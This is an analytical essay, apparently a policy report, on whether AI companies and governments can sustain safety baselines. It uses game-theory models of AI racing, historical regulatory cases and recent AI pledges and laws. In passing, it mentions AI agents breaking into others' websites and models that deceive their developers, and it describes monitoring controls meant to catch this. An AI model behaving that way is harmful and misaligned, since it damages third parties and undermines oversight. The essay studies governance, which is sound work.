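Schelling thought the prisoner's dilemma got more attention than it deserved, because people acting separately can end up with a bad result in many other ways. He thought it mattered more whether the better outcome would hold by itself once everyone expected it. When it would, as with driving on the same side of the road, people may be stuck in the worse outcome only because nobody wants to switch first. In other cases, including the prisoner's dilemma, each person would still gain by departing from the better outcome, so it needs coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make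 each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

### Prisoner's dilemma or mutual assurance

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that a shared baseline can hold by itself in a race to build superintelligence. Two sides each choose to build or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. Whoever builds first either controls the AI and gains at the other's expense, or loses control of it, a disaster for both. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

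Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9. The expected payoffs depend on the chance that the builder loses control:

| What a side does | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Builds while the other pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Pauses while the other pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds while the other builds | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pauses while the other builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

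At 5%, each side does better to build whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better if the other side builds, but pausing is better if the other side pauses. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

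The switch comes when building alone stops being worthwhile. If the gain from winning is *w*, the loss from a disaster is *d*, and the chance of disaster is *q*, this happens when *qd* exceeds (1 − *q*)*w*, or *q* > *w*/(*w* + *d*). The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Several heads of the leading AI companies have publicly put the risk at 10% or called it more than negligible, and the essay concludes that the companies' heads should find an agreement possible given their own views of the risk.

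Even when a mutual pause is possible, each side needs a lot of trust in the other if the risk is near the threshold. A side should pause only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is above (1 − *q*)*w*/(*qd*). In the example, that probability is 44% when the risk is 20%, 81% when the risk is 12%, and 100% when the risk is 10%. The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. It quotes the opposite view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that arms control in this field would be extremely unstable because breaking out of an agreement is too easy and too tempting.

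Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the second will build even if it is certain the first will pause. Evidence about how dangerous AI is can then matter as much as evidence about what the other side is doing. Personal motives can also raise the threshold. A reader of the essay objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning enormously, and its author agreed that heads of AI companies might think this way.

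Other assumptions could make agreement easier. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI could too, a side would do better to pause when the risk is high enough, even if the other kept building. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether "race" is the right word, since going fast isn't clearly good even for a purely selfish competitor.

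Public statements can't show which game the companies are in. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly give the same answer, because everyone in that game also prefers joint restraint to a joint race. It would be more revealing to ask Hassabis and Amodei whether they would still pause if they could secretly carry on.

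A shared baseline probably needs different enforcement for different kinds of harm. When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's website, most of the harm falls on the stranger, so the company behind the agent has little reason of its own to hold back, and a rule needs penalties. If the companies racing believe a disaster would kill their own people too, their situation is closer to an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the others do. A rule against causing such a disaster might then need inspectors, who can confirm that the others are complying, more than fines. The same company can face both situations with the same model.

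### When two firms slow down without a regulator

The pacing model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also gives exact cutoffs for how dangerous AI has to be before two firms slow down on their own. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. A disaster can happen only while technology is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profit grow at the rate *α*, while its rival's progress reduces that growth by *β*.

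The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, is a constant *λ* whenever technology is ahead of safety. Firms that both race see their profits grow at *α* − *β*. Firms that both keep level with safety research see them grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but run no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth rate and *λ* to the rate at which they might lose everything. Joint pacing is better for both firms when

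*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

If safety research moves at half speed (*g* = 0.5) and *α* − *β* is 0.1 a year, racing raises profit growth from 5% to 10% a year. Pacing is then better for both if the hazard is above 0.05, or about 5% a year.

But a firm may still race because it expects its rival to. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is higher. With *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, the possibilities are:

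| Hazard per year | Joint racing an equilibrium? | Lasting joint pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

The middle row is an assurance game. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down while its rival keeps racing would leave the leader only 1.5% worse off than racing, but even that is enough to keep it racing. A baseline could help a great deal here without heavy penalties, because it mainly has to convince each firm that the other will slow down.

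Below a hazard of 0.05, the firms don't want to pace, although everyone else may want them to. Suppose a disaster would harm outsiders ten times as much as the firms, and outsiders gained nothing from the extra speed. Counting everyone's losses, pacing would be better once the hazard reached roughly 0.005. Between 0.005 and 0.05, the firms would race and would gain nothing from an agreement, so only a rule from outside could slow them.

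That gap widens when profits grow quickly. If both firms' profits would double every year in a race, the lower cutoff rises to about 0.35, so they would carry on at any risk up to a 29% chance of disaster within a year. The model assumes that this growth lasts forever, and the cutoff would be lower if firms expected it to fade. Even so, the leading AI companies' recent growth makes it doubtful that they would slow down for profit alone.

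Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep level with it give up less growth. At *g* = 0.8, the two cutoffs in the table fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.06.

### The effect of hidden progress

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. This secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a company that cheats can build a lead unseen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this period as a fixed delay between a model's development and its release, and assume that profits and danger begin only at release.

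The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the same growth rates as in the table above, and firms that discount future profits at 20% a year, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 8 months |
| 0.08 | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. These limits are for slow-growing firms, and if every rate were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside them. An evaluator inside a firm helps sustain pacing only if it can tell the rival what it finds.

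Slightly better information isn't always enough, though. In an example from their other model, *Racing to Ruin*, the technology is very dangerous, stopping is permanent, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop on the same date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails and both race to disaster. If it takes less than 0.6, a firm is willing to stop first. An inspection scheme that shortens the delay only a little could therefore make matters worse, at least where trust is low.

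### Four tests of a baseline

Coverage, one of the four tests from the two-firm example, depends on which companies the baseline binds and what it requires them to do. One strong competitor outside the rule matters more than several weak ones, so counting signatories isn't enough. If danger arises while a company trains a model or uses it internally, a rule that applies only to released models leaves part of the race uncovered.

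Level is how much precaution the baseline demands, compared with what competitors would take anyway. In the race between two teams, a minimum of 0.5 changes nothing. Higher minimums reduce the risk but also increase the reward for breaking the rule while the other team obeys it:

| Minimum safety | Disaster risk if both obey | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
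| 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.350 | 0.358 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.450 | 0.479 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.544 |

A strict rule needs better enforcement than a lax one. The baseline also has to keep up with the technology. A month of testing that was adequate for one model may be far too little for a later model that can do more damage.

Verification shows whether a competitor has complied. Schelling notes that some choices, such as using snow tyres, are easy to see, while others, such as vaccination, are hidden from a passer-by, though a doctor may know the numbers. A model's release date is public, but the quality of the tests before it is not, so someone with access has to check them, and competitors have to trust that person. How quickly the results arrive also matters, as the models with delayed information show.

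The penalty is what a competitor loses if it is caught breaking the rule. As in the two-firm example, it has to be larger when inspectors miss some breaches. At a minimum of 0.9, a team gains 0.029 by breaking the rule, so a penalty of 0.03 is enough if inspectors catch every breach. If they catch one in twenty, the penalty has to be about 0.58, which is more than the rule-breaker expects to earn from the whole race. Weak verification can therefore require a penalty that a company couldn't pay. In an assurance game, by contrast, no penalty is needed if competitors are sure the others will comply.

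Penalties can also come from outside government. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary broker that arranges for AI companies to share computing power, data and discoveries, and charges a fee that pays for alignment research. Two companies that met through the broker might later deal directly to avoid the fee, and the broker would then exclude them from future deals. If a company saves 5 by avoiding the fee once but loses one deal a year, each worth 20 to it, it loses far more than it saves. The threat of exclusion is weak against a company that doesn't need such deals. Kapelko also warns that sharing resources speeds up the race, so the scheme would do harm if the research it paid for mostly made models more capable.

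## Governments that undercut each other and the baselines they agreed

Governments can set baselines for companies, but they also compete with each other. In Brandeis's history, states loosened their company laws to draw charters away from one another. Scholars still disagree about how common such undercutting is and when it does harm.

### Delaware company law

Delaware replaced New Jersey as the favourite legal home of large American companies long before William Cary called for national standards in 1974. Managers choose where a company incorporates, and Delaware gets part of its revenue from incorporation fees. Cary thought the state had won by pleasing managers, leaving shareholders with weaker protection.

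Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that if Delaware law let managers waste $5 of every $100 invested, investors would notice and pay only $95 for the shares. Companies could then raise more money by incorporating elsewhere, and managers who stayed would risk a takeover by someone who saw the waste. On this view, states compete to write laws that investors like.

The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that the difference held only for small companies and disappeared after 1996. In any case, Winter's reply applies only to people who set a price, such as shareholders, who can pay less for a badly governed company. It doesn't apply to people who live downwind of the company's factory.

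### Pollution and the California effect

When Congress wrote the main American pollution laws in the 1970s, it was "an article of faith" that states would lower their standards to attract business, according to The American Prospect (2001). The law professor Richard Revesz challenged that belief in 1992, arguing that a state that competes for factories still has to live with their smoke, and so has reason to keep its standards up.

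Suppose a factory would bring a state 100 in wages and taxes, but its smoke would do 30 of harm unless it installed a filter costing 10. A state that drops its filter rule gains 70. A state that keeps the rule can attract the factory just as well by cutting the factory's taxes by 10 to cover the filter, and it gains 90.

The result changes if 25 of the 30 in harm drifts over the border. Dropping the filter then leaves the state with 95, so the state drops it. Revesz accepted that pollution crossing state lines was a good reason for national rules. Critics such as Kirsten Engel also doubted that real states bargain as well as the ones in his argument, since a big employer can play states off against each other.

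Revesz also warned that if Congress sets baseline pollution standards, states that want factories can still compete by cutting taxes or worker protections, so the race may only shift to those areas.

In 1995, the political scientist David Vogel described a pull in the opposite direction, which he called the California effect. Carmakers had to meet California's strict emission limits to sell cars there. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they lost little by selling them elsewhere and gained if their rivals had to do the same. Other states then adopted California's limits.

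A company can escape Delaware's corporate law by filing papers in another state, but a carmaker can't escape California's car rules without giving up its customers there. The effect is therefore strongest for rules about a product and weaker for rules about how or where a company makes it.

### Where researchers have found undercutting

In a race to the bottom, a state that is stricter than its rivals should loosen its rules, while a laxer state should feel no pressure to tighten them. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in how American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but their reactions did not fit this pattern. In a doctoral thesis, Konisky likewise found that some states had weakened their efforts under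 competition and others had strengthened them.

A later study, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, did find the one-sided pattern in 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Both studies cover air pollution, so the choice of subject can't explain all of the difference in results. The pattern may have been detectable only over the longer period, and not in 16 years of data.

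Many states have also passed laws that forbid their own agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread.

Results on labour standards conflict too. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, found in data from 135 countries over 17 years that countries tended to cut their standards when others did. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves. Olney (2013) found that weaker employment protection attracted foreign investment and that countries undercut each other to get it. But Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, in *Has global trade competition really led to a race to the bottom*, found no race among countries that compete for export markets. Im and McLaren (2021) argue that, in theory, globalisation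 can either strengthen or weaken labour rights.

One caution about the positive findings is that a simple correlation between countries' standards looks the same whether the countries are lowering or raising each other's standards.

In several of these studies, governments undercut each other by weakening enforcement. This makes sense, because a government that repeals a popular law has to defend the decision, while one that sends out fewer inspectors may not have to. A baseline that covers only written law would miss this.

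### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much depends on the inspectors. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some audits cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, first checked how honest these audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit (at 75–100% of it), while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

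The researchers then randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the real cost of an audit, compared with the 24,000 that other plants reported paying. Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

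Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

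The pollution limits, the types of plant covered and the legal penalties had all stayed the same. The regulator was already willing to act, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, but it had lacked information it could trust. The experiment is therefore unusually direct evidence that better verification can make a failing baseline work if it is otherwise sound.

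Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the reform as a package, so their study can't show which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an assigned auditor. Some false reporting survived the reform. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%. Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the reform in 2012 but didn't put it into force until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds evaluations of development policy.

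### The 15% minimum tax

Governments have undercut each other most visibly on company tax. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average rate fell from over 47% in the early 1980s to 23.3% in 2021, according to *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026). In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum of 15% for multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million.

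The design removes most of the reward for undercutting. Suppose a company books €100 million of profit in a tax haven that charges 5%. The company's home country can now collect the other €10 million due under the 15% minimum. If it doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays €15 million in any case, so even a haven outside the agreement loses revenue by charging less than 15%.

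Coverage therefore doesn't require every haven to sign up. Koch and colleagues found that by 2026 only 33 of 218 jurisdictions had adopted all three main top-up rules, and 155, including China, India and the United States, had adopted none. But 14 of the 22 they class as havens had a domestic top-up tax. Countries were also more likely to adopt one when their main investors' home countries would otherwise collect the money. When the share of those investor countries with a home-country rule was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of adoption was about 7.7 points higher.

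The United States has weakened this pressure. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies (International Bar Association, *Unpicking Pillar Two*). Under a compromise reached in January 2026, other participating countries no longer charge top-up taxes on groups with an American parent, except for any domestic top-up tax owed where the groups book their profits, according to EY (2026).

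The official reason is that the United States has its own minimum taxes. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, doubts that these taxes meet the compromise's condition that there be "no material risk" of companies paying less than 15%. An American company with profits in the Cayman Islands, which have neither a corporate tax nor a top-up tax, now owes only American tax on those profits, while a German rival in the same position owes the full 15%. Other countries with large multinationals may ask for the same exemption.

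Early results are better than this history suggests. The OECD estimates that the global minimum tax raised €79–109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts (reported by Thomas for Reuters). *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it and, according to the OECD (2026), found no statistically significant loss of investment or jobs. A Guernsey official told the *Financial Times* that fewer than one in ten multinationals there was leaving because of the higher tax (quoted in Speck, 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*).

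The data cover only one year and predate the American exemption. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* argues that revenue has fallen short of what the OECD promised and that the damage to investment is still to come. The average OECD rate rose again, to 24.2% in 2025, but governments' need for money after the pandemic may be part of the reason.

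The 15% minimum corporate tax rate is well below what most rich countries charge, and the rules exempt some profit earned through real local activity, such as running factories. Ireland has kept its 12.5% rate and Hungary its 9% rate. Tax offices have an incentive to check for underpayment because they keep the money they recover.

As Revesz would have expected, competition has shifted, in this case toward tax credits. Suppose a company earns 100, pays 15 in tax and gets 5 back from the government as a credit. If the rules treat the 5 as a tax cut, the company has paid only 10% and owes a top-up of 5 to reach the 15% minimum, so it gains nothing. If they treat the 5 as income, the company has paid 15 on 105, or 14.3%, and owes only 0.75, so it keeps 4.25. The rules treat certain refundable credits as income, and Singapore, Ireland and Belgium are among the countries that have introduced or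 redesigned credits to qualify. Bermuda introduced a 15% tax and then passed a law offering credits to the companies that pay it. Koch and colleagues conclude that the minimum will probably reshape tax competition without ending it.

### Ships that need a port

Shipowners can register a vessel in a country it never visits. That country, the flag state, is responsible for the vessel's safety, but it earns fees from owners who may prefer a lenient regulator. If the vessel spills oil, the spill pollutes another country's coast.

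International conventions set the standards for ships, and ports do much of the enforcement. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, 14 European countries agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their harbours and share the results. Other regions made similar agreements. Inspectors apply the conventions even to ships whose flag state never ratified them. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ban repeat offenders. In Europe they detain roughly one ship for every 25 inspections.

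Ships under flags with bad records are inspected more often, and a day in harbour is expensive, so owners have a reason to avoid those flags. A registry can then win customers by having a good record. Ports could also undercut each other by letting ships through without proper checks to attract trade, which is why neighbouring countries needed a joint agreement.

The system depends on ships sooner or later needing a port that inspects properly. Since Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, a fleet of ageing tankers has grown up that hardly needs such ports. Estimates of its size range from several hundred ships to well over a thousand. The tankers carry sanctioned oil to buyers outside the Western system, often switch off their tracking signals or transfer cargo at sea, and sometimes fly the flag of a country that has never registered them. In May 2023 one such tanker,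 the 26-year-old *Pablo*, exploded off Malaysia. Three of its crew went missing, and the Malaysian authorities struggled to find an owner or insurer to pay for dealing with the wreck.

This is leakage, the movement of risky activity to places that a baseline doesn't cover. The inspections themselves haven't become laxer. Sanctions gave owners a large reward for leaving the system, and they had enough customers outside it to stay in business.

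### Bank capital since 1988

A bank's capital is the funding its owners provide, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. Holding less capital lets a bank grow faster and raises its owners' returns in good years, but taxpayers may bear the cost when it fails. In the 1980s American banks complained that stricter rules at home would drive business to Japanese rivals that held less capital. The United States and Britain agreed on a common standard in 1987, and other countries could see that their banks might have to meet it to operate in New York and London. In 1988 a committee in Basel that included Japan adopted the first international accord, Basel I.

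Basel I required capital of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 for every $100 lent to a company, $4 for a $100 home mortgage, and nothing for $100 lent to the government of a rich country. But a loan to a risky company needed the same $8 as a loan to a safe one and paid more interest, so the formula gave banks a reason to make riskier loans. A promise to lend that lasted less than a year needed no capital until the customer drew on it, and banks began selling 364-day credit lines.

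Basel II, agreed in 2004, tried to fix the formula by letting large banks estimate risk with their own models. This meant that the banks under inspection did part of the verification themselves. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed enough that an outlying bank's capital ratio could move two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. After the 2008 crisis, Basel III raised the requirements and added a simpler limit that does not use risk weights.

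Many countries outside the Basel Committee have copied its banking standards, but the committee can enforce them only by publishing its findings. It judged the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014, with no direct consequence. Britain and the EU have since postponed parts of the latest rules because the United States was late with its own, and neither wanted to burden its banks before its rivals did. Still, large banks hold far more capital than before 2008. National regulators also had their own reasons to want that after governments paid for the bailouts.

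### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Any country that kept making them would have saved money while other countries' cuts protected its people from ultraviolet light, so the temptation to free-ride looked strong.

The treaty barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them. It also restricted trade in products containing CFCs. Suppose staying outside saves a country 10 but loses it 0.5 in trade for each member. The country stays out when there are 10 members, because it loses only 5, but joins when there are 40, because staying out would lose it 20. In the race between five teams, each team that accepted the safety minimum made it more rewarding for the others to refuse it. Trade limits reverse that effect, so once enough countries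 have joined, others follow, and each new member gives the rest more reason to join. The economist Scott Barrett considers this a main reason for the treaty's success.

Members also paid poorer countries to switch and gave them extra time. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The original target was to halve CFC use, but members soon agreed to phase it out completely. They can also tighten existing limits without each country ratifying the change.

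Countries report their own production, but scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were declaring almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

Ozone was an easier problem than most. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. An American government analysis estimated that acting alone would cost the country $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Trade limits mattered more for countries with less to gain.

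### What the working baselines have in common

| Baseline | Coverage | Level | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax | Large multinationals, with an exemption for American groups | Low, and credits soften it | Tax offices, which keep what they find | Another country collects the tax |
| Ship inspection | Any ship that enters a participating port | Set by conventions | Port inspectors | Detention or a ban |
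| Bank capital | Most large banks | Raised after 2008 | National regulators, partly using banks' models | Bad publicity |
| Montreal Protocol | Every country | Tightened repeatedly | Countries' reports and air samples | Loss of trade |

In the tax, shipping and ozone agreements, members control something that outsiders want, whether the right to tax a parent company, a harbour or a market, so they can put pressure on countries that never signed. The threat is easier to believe because members lose little by applying the penalty and often gain. A tax office raises revenue, a port protects its own coast, and a ban on foreign CFCs shelters domestic producers. Basel's members could at first threaten to restrict access to New York and London, but they have little to use against a member that falls behind.

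Independent checking helps in every case, and the Gujarat reform suggests that other industries could copy it, since the reform changed only who chose, paid and rechecked the auditors. Other strengths are harder to transfer. Ships must dock somewhere, and CFCs leave a trace in the air that no government can hide, but the quality of a bank's risk model or an AI model's safety tests leaves no such trace. Cheap substitutes also made CFCs easier to give up, while no substitute lets a bank make loans without risk.

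Baselines also go out of date at different speeds. A 15% tax rate will mean much the same in ten years, but banks found ways around the Basel I formula within a few years of its adoption. Where firms keep inventing new products, members need a quick way to raise the baseline, as they have under the Montreal Protocol. Members must control enough of the market too, and sanctioned oil still moves because some tankers operate beyond the sanctioning countries' control. A large enough member can bargain its way out, as the United States did when it secured an exemption for its multinationals.

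## Baselines for AI in pledges and in law

AI companies have made three broad sets of safety pledges since 2023, two to the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover the most advanced models. Several proposals in Congress would go further, but none has become law.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by the following summer. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

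Jennifer Wang and three co-authors later scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so some that scored zero may have decent protections, but rivals can't rely on precautions they can't check.

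The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to name the risks it would not accept, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep those risks below a set limit. That limit is a safety level, although each company chose its own. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025.

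Nobody was responsible for deciding whether a company had broken its commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of violating the Seoul commitments, Google maintained that it had honoured them, and the dispute went no further. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, and its 2026 policy is in tension with them because it no longer promises a delay when close rivals are careless about safety.

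### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other people's systems. An internal team tests those controls, an outside auditor tests them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

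The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text allows that Congress or regulators might later make the steps compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to press accounts collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

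In December the White House announced dates for steps that the accord had left open:

| By the end of | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, choose an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene the board committee that checks compliance |

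Dates make a vague promise easier to check, since from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board deadline is also loosely worded, since the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

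The standards due in January are internal, so the six companies could all meet the deadline with different levels of safety. They have also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and the accord would become a much stronger baseline if they settled on strict ones.

Each company is to hire its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before a reform that made auditors there report far more honestly. The government's AI task force could make a similar change by having someone other than the companies choose and pay the auditors and recheck their work. This wouldn't change what the accord requires of models. AI audits are harder to recheck than smoke readings, so the improvement might well be smaller.

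### State laws and what they require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps with verification because employees often know what outsiders can't see. Developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Internal use is part of the race, and a rule that covered only released products would miss it.

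SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company that promises a month of testing and stops after a week breaks the law, while one that promises only a week doesn't. The law therefore makes promises more reliable but gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Disclosure still has some effect. Recruits and customers can compare the published frameworks, which strengthens whatever race to the top exists. A judge in a negligence case could also use the frameworks as a starting point for deciding what counts as proper care.

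New York came closer to setting a level of acceptable risk. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

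Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. By the rough estimate used earlier, releasing a model a month late could cost it $550 million. No company would accept such a delay to avoid a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. Bad publicity and later lawsuits may deter a company more than the fine does. A company could also face several fines at once, but it would take hundreds of fines to match the cost of the delay.

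The reporting duties are also narrow. After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian agency. A deadline of 15 days, or 72 hours, would help only if it covered such breaches. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers in dangerous ways, so it probably excludes a break-in that injured nobody. Even if the law covered the break-in, the report would go to California, and the victim might still not be told.

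Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is similar but adds a stronger check. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state. However, METR reported in November that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold between audits, so an auditor may approve procedures that a company wrote for much weaker models.

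A White House proposal could override all three laws. It would replace state AI laws with a federal standard and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If the federal standard were weak, the baseline would be lower than the states' rules but apply more widely.

### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act requires companies to reduce risk as well as describe it. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the serious risks it poses, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

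A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. A company that signs it decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, justifies that choice, and doesn't proceed with a model that exceeds the limit. Unlike in Seoul or California, a regulator can reject the limit the company proposes. Most leading Western developers signed, though xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

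Under the code, signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model may belong to a rival if the company knows enough about it, which in practice will rarely be true of a closed model. This exemption resembles OpenAI's 2025 clause about careless rivals, except that a company can't use a careless rival's model to lower the standard in the same way, because the code generally requires the reference model to have passed a full risk assessment of its own.

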